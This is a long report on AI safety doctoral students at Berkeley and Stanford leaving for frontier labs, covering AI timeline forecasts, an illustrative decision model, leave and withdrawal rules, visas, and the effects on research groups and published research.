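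The student needs to know when her own research will stop being useful, which isn't quite the same as either date. An automated coder might make her more productive for a while by running experiments for her. She would also understand the danger better as it came closer, so some work could be more valuable in 2029 than it is now.

Students hear some forecasts more often than others. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, encourages readers to take seriously the possibility that AI research could be automated within a few years. Qureshi's summary of this advice traces the view to conversations with researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. These researchers see the newest systems first, which makes their opinion valuable, but they also chose to work at companies that expect rapid progress. The advice also considers slower progress. It sketches three scenarios,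 in which AI takes from a couple of years to a few decades to outperform people at most tasks, and discusses what each would mean for a career.

Short timelines also strengthen the argument about access. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* qualifies the claim in its title by noting that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from scaling up current methods, so research on today's best models would be especially relevant, and that research is harder to do at a university. A student who comes to expect AGI sooner should therefore usually also lower her estimate of what she can achieve at Berkeley.

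### What advisers and students recommend

Much of the published advice is about whether to start a PhD, but the students a lab's safety team is interested in are often halfway through one. The advice is still useful because it shows what people in the field think a doctorate is for.

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, FAR AI founder Adam Gleave argues that a PhD is usually much better than the alternatives at training research leads, who choose the questions and direct the work. He doesn't think it is the best preparation for most safety jobs, though, and he recommends that people who want to become strong contributors to other people's experiments join a great team as research engineers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, which Gleave and Rohin Shah reviewed, similarly says that strong software engineers can apply for contributor jobs immediately, while a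 place on one of the ten best machine learning PhD programmes puts a person on track to become a research lead.

The decision for a student with an offer therefore depends on whether she already has the skills the programme was supposed to teach her. A fourth-year student who has led several papers may have most of them. A student who has mainly carried out her advisor's ideas may still lack many of them, and a lab might also hire her to carry out other people's ideas.

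*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes the most direct case for leaving. Before starting the PhD, its writer planned to reconsider it later. When they did, they found that the work was making them unhappy and no longer seemed useful, and they left. They think many more students should quit, and that some stay because they feel that quitting would mean failing or letting people down. They describe doctoral research as lonely, with long waits for feedback and perhaps one weekly meeting with a supervisor, who may not be an expert in the topic. They say the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

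Gleave responds that many complaints of this kind apply to any job that involves open-ended research. He was enjoying his own PhD when other people in AI safety told him they were surprised he was doing one. Both writers describe decisions that worked out for them, and students who regretted leaving or staying might be less likely to write about it.

A reply to the German essay takes the opposite view. Its writer recommends a PhD to anyone who wants to do research and can get a place, because it's the easiest way for someone without a doctorate to get research funding. The writer also thinks the effective altruism movement, which supports much AI safety work, shouldn't tell its researchers to drop out. The reply also advertises a doctoral training centre at Lancaster University. The German essay does list good reasons to do a PhD, including the freedom to develop judgement about which ideas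 are worth pursuing.

Advice to start a PhD can make leaving one seem easier. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* tells applicants that they aren't locked in for six years and can leave if they think AI timelines are short or a better opportunity comes up. It adds that leaving may upset the advisor and harm the safety community. A professor reading this might reasonably hesitate to take on the next applicant from that community, since her group would pay for the training and a lab would get most of the benefit.

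Students' own accounts are scarce. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a student lists short timelines first among the main reasons to leave, along with the quality of the education and a lack of time for research. The writer mentions exams and problem sets, so is probably an undergraduate. Fourth-year PhD students have few courses left, and Berkeley students don't need to leave to be near the safety community, which the writer says gathers around Berkeley and Washington. The importance the writer gives to timelines may still apply to doctoral students.

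### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows how timelines, the value of university research and the value of the degree interact. All the inputs are invented, so the results are not evidence about what any real student should do.

Suppose a year of the student's work is worth 1 at a lab and a fraction u of that at the university. She needs T more years to finish her degree, which then multiplies the value of each later year by m. Suppose also that useful work could end for everyone, perhaps because AI takes over the research, and that the risk of this is a constant h per year. The chance that useful work is still possible after t years is then e^(−ht).

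If she leaves now, the expected value of her future work is that chance added up over all future years, which comes to 1/h. If she finishes first, she produces u a year until T and m a year afterwards, for an expected total of [u(1 − e^(−hT)) + m·e^(−hT)]/h. Multiplying both totals by h shows that finishing wins if

u(1 − e^(−hT)) + m·e^(−hT) > 1

or, after rearranging, if m > u + (1 − u)e^(hT). The table gives the value that m must exceed in several cases. Its second column converts each h into the number of years by which useful work has an even chance of having ended.

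| h | Median years left | T = 3, u = 0.5 | T = 3, u = 0.8 | T = 1, u = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 23 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.17 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.16 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

With three years left and university work worth half as much as lab work, the degree must make her later work 17 percent more valuable if h is 0.1, or 73 percent if h is 0.3, for staying to be worthwhile. If useful work ended at the forecast dates, the first row would roughly match the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, and the rows for 0.2 and 0.4 the AI Futures medians. That assumption is doubtful, because an automated coder need not make safety researchers useless.

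The threshold depends heavily on how much of the degree remains. At h = 0.3, a student with one year left needs only a 17 percent improvement, as does a student with three years left at h = 0.1. Students also receive the qualification only at the end, so one who is nearly finished can get all of it for little extra time. Jenner had about two and a half years left at the target pace when he joined Google DeepMind, so under the model, finishing would have required a larger improvement in his case than for someone with a chapter left to write.

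Short timelines may also reduce u, as the argument about access implies. If h is 0.3 and university work is worth a quarter as much as lab work, m must exceed 2.09.

In the model, someone who leaves is exactly as productive after three years at a lab as on her first day. This is plainly wrong, so m has to measure the benefit of the degree beyond what she would have learned in those three years. The decision is also final in the model, but in reality a student on leave may be able to return, and one who stays can reconsider every semester. Whether the option to return or the option to leave later is more valuable depends on whether the place in the programme or the lab's offer is harder to get back.

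A student also doesn't know h, and using its average value can overstate the threshold. Suppose she thinks h is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.3, with T = 3 and u = 0.5. The average rate, 0.165, gives a threshold of about 1.32. Averaging the value of her work across the two cases lowers the threshold to about 1.08, because useful work lasts ten times as long on average when h is 0.03, giving her far more years to benefit from the degree. The result would reverse if a year of work just before powerful AI arrives were worth many ordinary years, as some people who leave probably believe.

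Finally, m could be below 1. A student who spends three more years on a dissertation might fall behind on the methods the labs use, or apply when the labs have fewer openings. Finishing can then be the better choice only if her university work is worth more than the lab job (u above 1), as it might be for someone whose research depends on criticising the labs.

### Do short timelines justify leaving?

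Beliefs about time can give a student good reason to leave. If she has good reason to think that h is about 0.3 or higher, has three years left and wants to contribute to experiments on frontier models, finishing is worthwhile only if the degree raises the value of her later work by more than half. Gleave doesn't think that a PhD is the best training for that kind of job, and the labs don't require one. If someone tells her to wait for better evidence, she might also reply that the evidence may become conclusive only when the automated systems arrive, which would be too late for her to act on it.

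But 2028 is one estimate among several, and it concerns programming. A student who accepts it still has to explain why her research would lose its value then. If she is surrounded by people who expect AGI soon, she may also treat their confidence as independent evidence when they have mostly been talking to one another. Berkeley is a likely place for this. A job offer with a deadline also makes any decision feel urgent, however far away AGI is.

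Short timelines seem to justify leaving only for students who have years of the degree left, have a specific project that needs a lab's own models, and don't plan to become professors, who need the degree. For a student in her last year, finishing looks better on most assumptions, because the short delay would matter little even if the AI Futures Project is right. Many students fall between these cases, and for them the value of the degree and the quality of the project probably matter more than the forecast.

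A student can check how much her decision depends on her timelines by asking whether she would still take the job if she fully believed the 2050 forecast. If so, the pay, the models or the colleagues are reason enough, and she can judge them without a deadline. Otherwise, her case for leaving depends on the short forecast being roughly right, and she should be able to say why she trusts it over the 2050 one.

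## How a student leaves: leave of absence, withdrawal, visas and return

The risk of leaving depends partly on whether a student can come back. Stanford students can take a leave of absence, while Berkeley's computer science students generally withdraw and must ask the department to readmit them if they want to return. At both universities, finishing a degree while working at a lab is much easier if only the dissertation is left.

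### Leave of absence at Stanford

Stanford expects graduate students to enrol every quarter except the summer until they graduate. A student who wants a break must get a leave approved before the quarter begins, and the head of her programme can refuse. Under Stanford's *5.3.1 Leaves of Absence* (2019), a leave lasts at most one year. The university extends it only in unusual circumstances, and a student's leaves can total at most two years. The policy doesn't list acceptable reasons, so the department decides whether a job at Anthropic is acceptable.

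A student on leave loses her research pay, most fellowships and, generally, her university housing. If the leave starts before autumn classes begin, Stanford cancels her health cover back to 1 September, but if she enrols in autumn and leaves in winter or spring, the cover continues until 31 August. A lab's salary and health plan would more than replace most of what she loses.

The lost time is harder to replace, because the five-year limit on candidacy keeps running during the leave. A student who became a candidate at the end of her second year and immediately took two years off would return with three years to pass the qualifying examination, propose a thesis and write it. She can't take the examination while on leave. Stanford extends the limit by a year for pregnancy leave, but not for leave to take a job.

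The limits on leave are awkward for a student who leaves because of short timelines. A one-year leave from autumn 2026 would end before both of the AI Futures Project's median dates for an automated coder. With the extension, it would end in autumn 2028, a few months after the earlier date, when she would have a much better idea of whether that forecast was right.

If she neither enrols nor extends the leave by the deadline, the registrar closes her degree programme. She can correct this within the same quarter, but after that she has to apply for reinstatement. A student who has filed a "Request to Permanently Withdraw from Degree Program" must also apply for reinstatement if she wants to return.

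Under Stanford's *5.4.1 Program Discontinuation and Reinstatement* (2024), a programme deciding whether to reinstate a student may consider her record when she left, what she did while away, how long she was gone and whether it can afford to support her. The application has a fee, and if her candidacy has expired, the programme must extend it first. Good research at a lab would presumably help her case, but not much if no professor had money for another student.

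### Withdrawal and readmission at Berkeley

UC Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences handbook has sections on withdrawal and readmission but none on leave of absence. A Berkeley student who says she is on leave at a lab has therefore probably withdrawn and hopes to return, unless she is still registered.

To withdraw, a Berkeley student submits an online form and, as advised in the handbook, tells the graduate advisor, an administrator in her department. If she does this before the first day of teaching, the university cancels her charges for the semester and puts no note on her transcript. If she withdraws later in the semester, it reduces her tuition depending on the date but still charges the full health insurance and transit fees, according to UC Berkeley's *Cancellation and Withdrawal*. She can avoid these charges by starting the job between semesters.

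The withdrawal instructions require only students who don't plan to return to complete the exit survey. The survey could therefore miss students who leave for a lab intending to return but never do.

A Berkeley student applies to return at least six weeks before the semester starts. Besides the professor's letter of support, she has to explain what has changed since she left and how she will pay for her studies. If she wants to use courses more than seven years old and has no approved study plan on file, she must also justify using them. Graduate students who return to the same degree within five years re-enrol instead of applying for admission again, according to *Campus Policies*, a guide from UC Berkeley's Fung Institute, which runs the university's Master of Engineering. Stanford's maximum leave is far shorter than five years, but a Stanford student who returns on time gets her place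 back without a new decision, while a Berkeley student needs approval.

### Keeping the degree alive from a lab job

A student can avoid both leave and readmission by staying registered. Berkeley students must take at least 12 units a semester, which can all be research units. Someone with a full-time job would need her advisor to agree that she is still doing enough research to earn the units.

She would also have to pay tuition, since she would probably give up the research appointment that covers it. Under the University of California's *2026-27 Tuition and Fee Levels* (2025), tuition and the student services fee total $7,533 a semester, plus campus fees and health insurance. Stanford's normal minimum is eight units a quarter, which costs engineering students, including computer scientists, $15,100 under the *2026-2027 Graduate and Professional Tuition Rates*. Over an academic year, that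 comes to $15,066 at Berkeley and $45,300 at Stanford, or about 4 and 13 percent of $350,000, where Anthropic's alignment salaries start.

Both universities charge much less near the end of the degree. Stanford's TGR status, for dissertation-only students, costs $4,254 a quarter. A student who has met every requirement and only needs to register in order to graduate may pay $150 for that last quarter.

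Berkeley's equivalent of the last quarter is the filing fee. It is half the semester's student services fee, or $322.50 in the University of California's *2025-26 Additional Fees and Deposits*, and would be $336 at the 2026–27 rate. A student can use it once, in the semester after one in which she was registered, and only if she has nothing left to do except file the dissertation. It doesn't include health insurance, and she can't hold a research or teaching appointment while using it. If she misses the deadline, she must apply for readmission or wait until the summer. US citizens and permanent residents who were enrolled in the spring can file that summer without enrolling again, so one of them could join a lab in June and submit in August without paying for another semester.

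If a Berkeley student with a research or teaching appointment files her dissertation early in the semester so that she can graduate before starting the job, the university may withdraw the money that covers her fees.

Berkeley also offers in-absentia registration for students whose research takes them away from campus. They pay 15 percent of tuition and the student services fee. The University of California's *2025-26 Mandatory Systemwide Charges for Graduate Students Registered in Absentia* (2025) lists this as $1,080 a semester, and it would be about $1,130 at the 2026–27 rates. The university's *Fee Policy for Graduate Student In Absentia Registration* (2021) requires doctoral students to be candidates, to need to work outside the local region and to show that the work is part of the degree. They can normally register this way for up to two years.

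That probably rules out lab jobs in San Francisco, although the graduate dean decides where the local region ends. The department's handbook is stricter and refers to research outside California. A Berkeley candidate working for Google DeepMind in London might qualify if her professors agreed that the job was dissertation research.

Part-time work at a lab would be easier to combine with the degree, though the student would have to negotiate it with the lab and her advisor. A Berkeley research appointment is at most half-time during the semester, but in practice the dissertation takes most of the remaining time, leaving little for a second job.

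A student could also use a paper written at a lab as a dissertation chapter if her advisor accepts it. Dissertations are public, so the company would have to approve the results for publication. She would also need to show what she contributed herself. OpenAI's experiment with weak models supervising stronger ones had 12 authors, and a chapter based on work like that might need to explain carefully who did what.

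Trenton Bricken, who has a Harvard doctorate, works at Anthropic, where he has worked on getting Claude to detect misalignment automatically, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Its profile doesn't date either the degree or the job, so it doesn't show whether he joined the company before graduating. Lawrence Chan, at METR, is a clearer example of combining doctoral study with a job if CHAI's description of him is still current, but his case does not yet show that this arrangement leads to a degree.

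### International students

International students have to settle their right to work before they withdraw. Most hold F-1 status, which depends on being enrolled. When a student leaves, her university must notify the Department of Homeland Security, according to UC Merced, another University of California campus. According to the University of Arizona's *Authorized Early Withdrawal*, a student whose university authorised the withdrawal must stop all work and leave the country within 15 days. Her immigration record can't be reactivated. A student who withdraws without telling the international office loses her status and must leave immediately.

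A leave of absence has the same problem, because a student on leave isn't enrolled either. Stanford's international office has to review her request, and if she spends five months or more outside the United States, her F-1 status ends and she needs a new form to re-enter.

An F-1 student may be able to work off campus through curricular practical training while still enrolled. According to *Maintaining Your Status*, a 2013 Department of Homeland Security page, the job must be an integral part of the curriculum and directly related to the student's field. Berkeley students who do this training in the summer enrol in a special zero-unit course. Curricular practical training suits an internship at a lab much better than a permanent job.

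For international students, the main route from a degree to a job is optional practical training (OPT). Under the long-standing rules, it allows 12 months of work at each degree level, and science and engineering graduates can apply for another 24. It usually follows a completed degree, but a doctoral student who has finished everything except the dissertation can apply earlier, so reaching that stage matters more to an international student than to an American one. An international student who leaves in her second year might be able to switch to a master's, graduate and use OPT based on that degree.

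Two common work visas do not require a PhD. The H-1B is for jobs that require at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject. Company employers face an annual cap, with 20,000 extra places for people who have a master's or higher degree from a US university, so a master's earned along the way improves a student's chances. The O-1 has no degree requirement, but the applicant must show extraordinary ability. A well-known fifth-year student might qualify with a few widely cited papers, but a second-year student would usually find it much harder.

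The order in which a student withdraws and changes visa status can also affect what her employer pays. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. Guidance the following month exempted people who changed status from inside the country, so a student who withdrew and went home before changing status could have cost her employer far more. The payment was due to lapse after a year unless he extended it, and the government has been revising other student and work visa rules too. A student with an offer should check the current rules with the lab's lawyers and her international office before she files anything with the university.

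A student's return can also cost the department more. Berkeley charges international students an extra $7,551 a semester in nonresident tuition until they advance to candidacy. A professor might have to find that money before promising to support a returning second-year international student.

### Leaving in year two or year five

The table compares two students who progress at the usual pace, one leaving at the end of her second year and the other at the end of her fifth. Costs are for 2026–27.

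| | End of year two | End of year five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main requirements left | Qualifying exam, proposal, dissertation | Dissertation |
| Time left at Berkeley's target pace | 3.5 years | Half a year |
| Staying registered at Berkeley | $7,533 a semester | $7,533 a semester, or $336 once if ready to file |
| Staying registered at Stanford | $15,100 a quarter | $4,254 a quarter, then $150 |
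| Stanford candidacy left after two years' leave | 3 years | None |
| Optional practical training | Usually needs a master's first | May be possible before the PhD |

A fifth-year student is usually better off staying registered than taking a leave, especially at Stanford, where a two-year leave would use up the rest of her candidacy. Even if she loses her stipend, she can recover almost everything else if she has kept her advisor's support. She may also already have a master's degree.

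The courses the second-year student has passed are the easiest thing for her to recover if she returns. At Berkeley she could take a master's before leaving if she has met its requirements. If she withdraws without one, she may have no degree from her two years of study unless she comes back. To return, she would have to find a professor willing to fund her for several more years, possibly on a topic her old group has since finished or dropped.

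Pay may discourage her from returning more than any of these rules. Leaving a $350,000 job to spend 3.5 years at Berkeley would cost her roughly $1 million before tax, even if she were paid at the top step of the research pay scale. The fifth-year student would give up about $150,000 by returning for her last half-year, and could avoid most of that loss by writing her dissertation in the evenings.

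People who leave early seem to return only rarely, though no figures confirm this. Stanford's completion statistics don't show how many students came back from leave. None of the Berkeley students known to have joined a frontier lab partway through the PhD is on record as having returned. However, Jenner and Treutlein have been away for less than three years, and if they withdrew, they could still ask to re-enrol, which Berkeley allows for five years.

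## What departures do to advisors' research groups

A student who withdraws from Berkeley has five years to apply to return, but her advisor's group has to manage without her in the meantime. Nobody seems to have measured how much such departures harm the safety groups at Berkeley and Stanford. The published evidence is mostly about professors who leave or AI doctoral students in general, so the effects on safety groups must largely be inferred.

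### How a group passes on its skills

A professor with eight or ten students can't teach all of them every day, so the senior students do much of the training. They show newer students how to run experiments and which results to distrust. A newer student typically helps with a senior student's project, then leads one, and eventually has helpers of her own. A group can keep going like this for decades, although nearly everyone except the professor leaves within about six years.

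Erik Jenner worked with Adam Gleave, then a PhD student at CHAI, during an internship there. Jenner would be one of the centre's senior students himself by now if he had not left for Google DeepMind. He mentors people in the MATS programme, so new researchers still benefit from his training, though they are probably not the ones starting PhDs at CHAI.

Senior students also maintain the group's shared resources, such as code and datasets, some of which take years to build. The Berkeley labs that produced Spark and Ray, two widely used open-source systems for spreading computing work over many machines, ran on five-year horizons, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. A PhD takes about as long, so a student who joins such a project at the start and leaves after three years misses the stage when outsiders begin to depend on it.

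A professor usually wins a grant by proposing several years of research, then pays students out of it. If a student leaves halfway through, the professor still has to deliver the research.

### Losing a third- or fourth-year student

When a student leaves, her own project suffers first. If she wrote most of the code, a successor may need months to understand it, and the professor may drop the project instead. A younger student who was helping her might lose the paper he had planned to build his thesis on.

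Replacing a doctoral student who leaves takes years. Jenner left in his sixth semester, and a replacement who started in autumn 2025 would reach that semester in spring 2028. A postdoctoral researcher could contribute sooner, as Ben Plaut did when he joined CHAI after his Stanford PhD, but postdocs generally cost more and stay only a few years.

Invented numbers help to separate the loss of research from the loss of mentors. Suppose one student joins a group each year and a full PhD takes 5.5 years. A student produces 0.2 units of research in the first year, 0.5 in the second, 0.8 in the third and 1 a year after that. A student who finishes then produces 4 units in 5.5 funded years, while one who leaves after three years produces 1.5.

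| Share who leave after year three | Research per funded year | First- to third-years for each older student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| A quarter | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| Half | 0.65 | 2.4 |

If half the students leave, research per funded year falls by only 11 percent, because the professor can spend the money that would have paid them on someone else. But each older student then has twice as many younger ones to help. Admitting more students doesn't fix this, since they all start as beginners. The drop is larger than 11 percent if younger students learn more slowly with less help, which seems likely.

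The bottom row matches the CHAI students who entered in 2022, but there were only four of them. Nobody has published an account of how the centre's other students fared afterwards.

### What the advisor may gain

An advisor whose former student works at Anthropic has a collaborator who knows both the group's work and the company's problems. The former student might steer the group towards questions that matter for the newest models, as far as confidentiality allows, and may also help it get early access to a model. However, the company decides who gets access, and the arrangement could end when the former student changes jobs.

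Her success may also attract applicants who want the same kind of job. PhD applications to the University of Chicago's computer science department have risen by about 12 percent in a few years, its chair, Henry Hoffman, told Fortune magazine. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, attributes the popularity of such programmes largely to the pay graduates can expect. Companies also fund some university research. Google, for example, is working with Chicago on trustworthy AI.

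Most of these benefits don't depend on the student leaving early. If she graduates and then joins Anthropic, her advisor gets the same collaborator and reputation, plus two or three more years of her research. Leaving early mainly gives the advisor the contact sooner and frees the student's funding.

Hoffman doesn't think advisors should resist these departures. One of his department's star students, who had no professional experience, dropped out to take a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. When students can already get the job they want, he said, "there's no reason to force them to keep going." This is one of the few cases in which a university has confirmed that a student left for an AI company before finishing the degree. But the student was at Chicago, and nothing suggests the job was in safety.

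### How admissions respond

A professor who expects students to leave can try to choose ones who will stay. Shortly before Naomi Saphra became an assistant professor at Boston University, The Information, a technology news site, reported that she planned to weigh applicants' qualifications against the likelihood that they would stay rather than leave quickly for a company. Applications weren't due until December, but she was already getting many emails from people who wanted to join her group, which works on how computers process language.

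These two criteria conflict because the skills that impress a professor also impress a lab. With the invented numbers, if the professor can't refill a place, an applicant with an even chance of leaving after three years has to be about 45 percent more productive than one who is certain to finish to be worth as much to her. If she can refill it immediately, 12 percent is enough. A new assistant professor with two students probably has more reason to be cautious than a professor with ten, since she has nobody else to train the next arrivals.

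It's also hard to predict who will leave. An applicant to a safety group who says she expects powerful AI by 2028 gives the professor a reason to reject her, so she may learn not to mention it. Professors might then rely on cruder signs, such as an internship at a lab or a connection with MATS. These could mislead them. Gleave, for example, was deeply involved in AI safety and still completed his PhD.

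Saphra's case is a single example, and her field is natural language processing. There doesn't seem to be any public evidence that professors at Berkeley or Stanford screen applicants for safety groups this way.

Competition with companies can begin before a student enrols. Larry Birnbaum, a computer science professor at Northwestern University, told Fortune that he had tried to recruit a promising researcher whom Google was also pursuing. When the researcher visited Google, the company arranged conversations with its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

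### When the professor leaves

Professors are also moving to the labs, and one professor's departure can affect a whole research group. *The Atlantic* found more than 80 current and former professors at four AI companies, according to *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of its article. That count is probably low, but it also includes physicists, philosophers and economists, and people who may have left their universities years ago. An older study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, cited by the Linux Foundation, is easier to interpret. It found that 211 AI faculty left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 went to companies and 62 founded start-ups.

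Three recent cases come from Berkeley and Stanford computer science:

- Jelani Nelson stepped down as chair of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer sciences department in 2026 to begin an industrial leave at Anthropic. He joined the pretraining team, which is not a safety team, according to the Chinese report *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？*, which cites Berkeley's announcement.
- Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs in July 2026. One of his PhD students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open-source language model. It was unclear at the time whether he would go on teaching, according to 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.
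- Anca Dragan of Berkeley directs safety work at Google DeepMind. She wanted the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article about AI companies and universities.

Only Dragan's case is about safety. It is also the closest to these students, because she is one of Lawrence Chan's two advisors. If she stopped supervising him, he would still have his other advisor, Stuart Russell, on campus.

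A student with only one advisor is more exposed when that advisor leaves for a company. A professor on leave may keep supervising from the company, but is likely to have less time. If the professor stops supervising, a fourth-year student has to find someone else who understands the topic and can fund the remaining years. That makes a lab's offer more attractive, particularly if it comes from the professor's new employer. A professor's departure can therefore cause students to leave too, although no such case has been documented at Berkeley or Stanford.

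Younger professors are the most likely to leave. 爱范儿 reports that a 2026 working paper, which followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, found that those under 40 were roughly six times as likely to leave a university as those over 40. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* also attributes the rise in moves to young researchers, some of whom go to companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Google fits that description, but OpenAI and Anthropic are too young. Young professors are often still training their first few students, who have no older students in the group to turn to.

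Leave is supposed to be temporary, but a university should probably not count on getting someone back, because the working paper found that about 70 percent of the researchers who moved to a company were still at one five years later. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March 2026. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*.

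### How much harm academics see

Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, thinks the knock-on effects of this year's faculty departures are far more serious than most people realise. He thinks professors should ideally spend time in industry and then bring what they learned back to their students. But 张 reports that Gonzalez expects most colleagues who have gone to AI labs on sabbatical to stay there. Gonzalez says he would find it very hard to give up a company's resources and return to doing research with poorly equipped graduate students.

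Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, argues that the West will struggle to compete with Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify, if its best researchers go to companies that keep their models closed. This matters particularly to safety groups, because their interpretability research depends on open models. They could use Chinese ones, but if a neighbouring group built a model, its members could explain how they trained it.

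In June 2025, Fortune interviewed professors and department chairs at Chicago, Northwestern, New York University and Johns Hopkins, who disagreed about whether AI companies' offers amounted to a brain drain. Anasse Bari of New York University said the offers were affecting academia "significantly". Others were less worried and saw universities as a thriving part of a booming job market. Anton Dahbura described the outlook at Johns Hopkins as rosy. The university was opening a data science and AI institute with plans for 750 PhD students and more than 100 new faculty.

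The disagreement is partly about what universities are for. If their job is to train researchers, a student who gets an excellent job is a success, perhaps even without the degree. Hoffman's comment fits this view. But if universities should also do research that companies won't, where the student works matters a great deal. Bari points out that university labs are among the few places exploring alternatives to the design behind today's language models.

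Gonzalez and Chayes were responding to professors leaving in 2026, while Fortune's interviews were a year earlier and largely about new PhDs. Everyone Fortune interviewed was committed to a faculty job, so the sample left out anyone who had chosen a company job instead. Neither Gonzalez and Chayes nor the people Fortune interviewed were talking about safety groups.

Departures could hurt a research group focused on AI safety more or less than the average group. Its students may be more likely to leave because they expect powerful AI soon. But many of them care more about reducing the risks from AI than about building up a university group, and their advisors may too. An advisor who believes that a student will do more good at Google DeepMind might encourage her to go, even if that hurts the group somewhat.

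### Testing the remedies

Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in their *Nature* essay, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, that universities shouldn't try to outbid companies for star researchers. They recommend that universities instead build AI for the public, pay their researchers more equally, and offer intellectual and civic rewards that companies can't. The full text is on Schneier on Security under the title *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*.

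Under the second proposal, universities would raise the pay of graduate students and postdocs and limit raises for prominent professors. This would help students pay rent, but even if Stanford doubled its minimum pay, Anthropic's lowest alignment salary would still be three times as high. Limiting professors' raises could also lead more of them to leave. However, the top 1 percent of AI researchers in companies earn about $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for their counterparts in universities, so modest raises probably wouldn't keep many professors either.

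Intellectual freedom is more promising, since a university can offer it cheaply. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that companies can hire researchers for about 20 percent less if they let them publish. For a $350,000 job, that values the freedom to publish at about $70,000 a year, which is more than Stanford's minimum pay but only about a quarter of the gap between that pay and $350,000. Some safety researchers, especially those who want to criticise the labs, would value this freedom more highly, while others may find that a lab lets them publish enough.

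Their example of public AI is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The developers released the model's weights, code and training data and documented how they made it. A safety researcher could use these to study how a behaviour emerges during training, which is usually impossible with a commercial model. Shared computing like this would also help with Gonzalez's complaint about equipment. It would help a student who wants to work on the most capable models less, because Apertus doesn't try to compete with them.

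Joint appointments address the loss of advisors more directly. Before ChatGPT, labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind often let established academics keep at least a part-time university post and continue training students. Some of the professors Fortune interviewed said these arrangements were as common as ever, but Bari said they had declined because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. The number of hours a week a professor keeps for supervision matters most to students, and a university could set a minimum before approving the appointment.

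Professors can make their groups less vulnerable to departures by having two students share each large project, having students document their code as they go, and giving every student a second advisor. These steps cost little money, though pairing students means the group can run fewer projects.

OpenAI's graduate fellowships are the remedy aimed most directly at safety students. The stipend was about $16,500 more than Stanford's current minimum, but it lasted one year, which is too short to keep a student who has three left. Labs could also let students finish their degrees before starting work, which would be a small concession when a student is half a year from graduating. But a company that expects to automate much of its own research by 2028 is unlikely to hold a job open for a second-year student until 2030.

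## What departures do to published safety research

When a student leaves for a lab, her advisor's group is affected immediately, but the published literature takes longer to show any effect because papers she had already started keep appearing. Two economics studies from 2026 found that AI researchers publish much less after they move to companies. Neither study reported results for safety research separately, and safety might be an exception because the labs' safety teams do publish and can run some experiments that universities can't.

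### Papers, patents and pay after a move

The economists Ufuk Akcigit, Craig Chikis, Emin Dinlersoz and Nathan Goldschlag wrote the study of 42,000 AI researchers that the Becker Friedman Institute summarised. They matched published researchers to US Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings from 2001 to 2021. They count someone as an AI researcher if most of their papers are in AI or a neighbouring field, such as machine learning or computer vision.

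Akcigit and colleagues studied moves between 2004 and 2018. They compared people who moved from a university to a company with people who moved from one university job to another, matched by field, age and year. Both groups had shown that they were willing to change jobs. A simple comparison of people who left universities with those who stayed could mislead, because the two groups may differ.

The table converts their estimates into percentages. Every figure is relative to the researchers who moved within academia.

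| Years after the move | Papers per year | Chance of publishing any paper that year | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −25% | −13 points | +34% |
| 1 | −49% | −29 points | +45% |
| 2 | −59% | −29 points | +57% |
| 3 | −65% | −30 points | +63% |

The number of papers falls gradually, probably because people finish and publish what they had in progress. People who went to companies averaged 2.09 papers a year before the move, so a 65 percent drop means roughly 1.4 fewer papers a year.

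Patents, by contrast, rose by 530 percent after three years. These researchers started from an average of only 0.06 patents a year, so the gain is about a third of a patent a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly double the original rate to 18 times it.

The 63 percent gain in earnings is large for science. Across all fields, scientists who left universities gained 23 percent over those who moved within academia. The pay gap has also widened most for the best-paid people. In 2001, the top 1 percent of AI researchers in companies earned $294,000 more than the top 1 percent in universities, in 2015 dollars. By 2021, that gap had grown fivefold to about $1.5 million, while the same gap for scientists in general had grown by 75 percent. Average real pay for AI researchers in universities fell by 22 percent over the period, though Akcigit and colleagues think this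 is partly because the field now includes more PhD students and adjunct teachers.

In this study, "industry" means any employer outside higher education, so the 65 percent figure would also include researchers who joined non-profits such as METR.

### Accepted and rejected authors

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed about 150,000 computer scientists by linking their conference papers to their online professional profiles. They focused on moves to six "top firms": Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. The list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

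Three years after finishing a PhD, about 5 percent of 2005 graduates were at a top firm and 26 percent were on the tenure track. For 2020 graduates, the shares were 11 and 15 percent.

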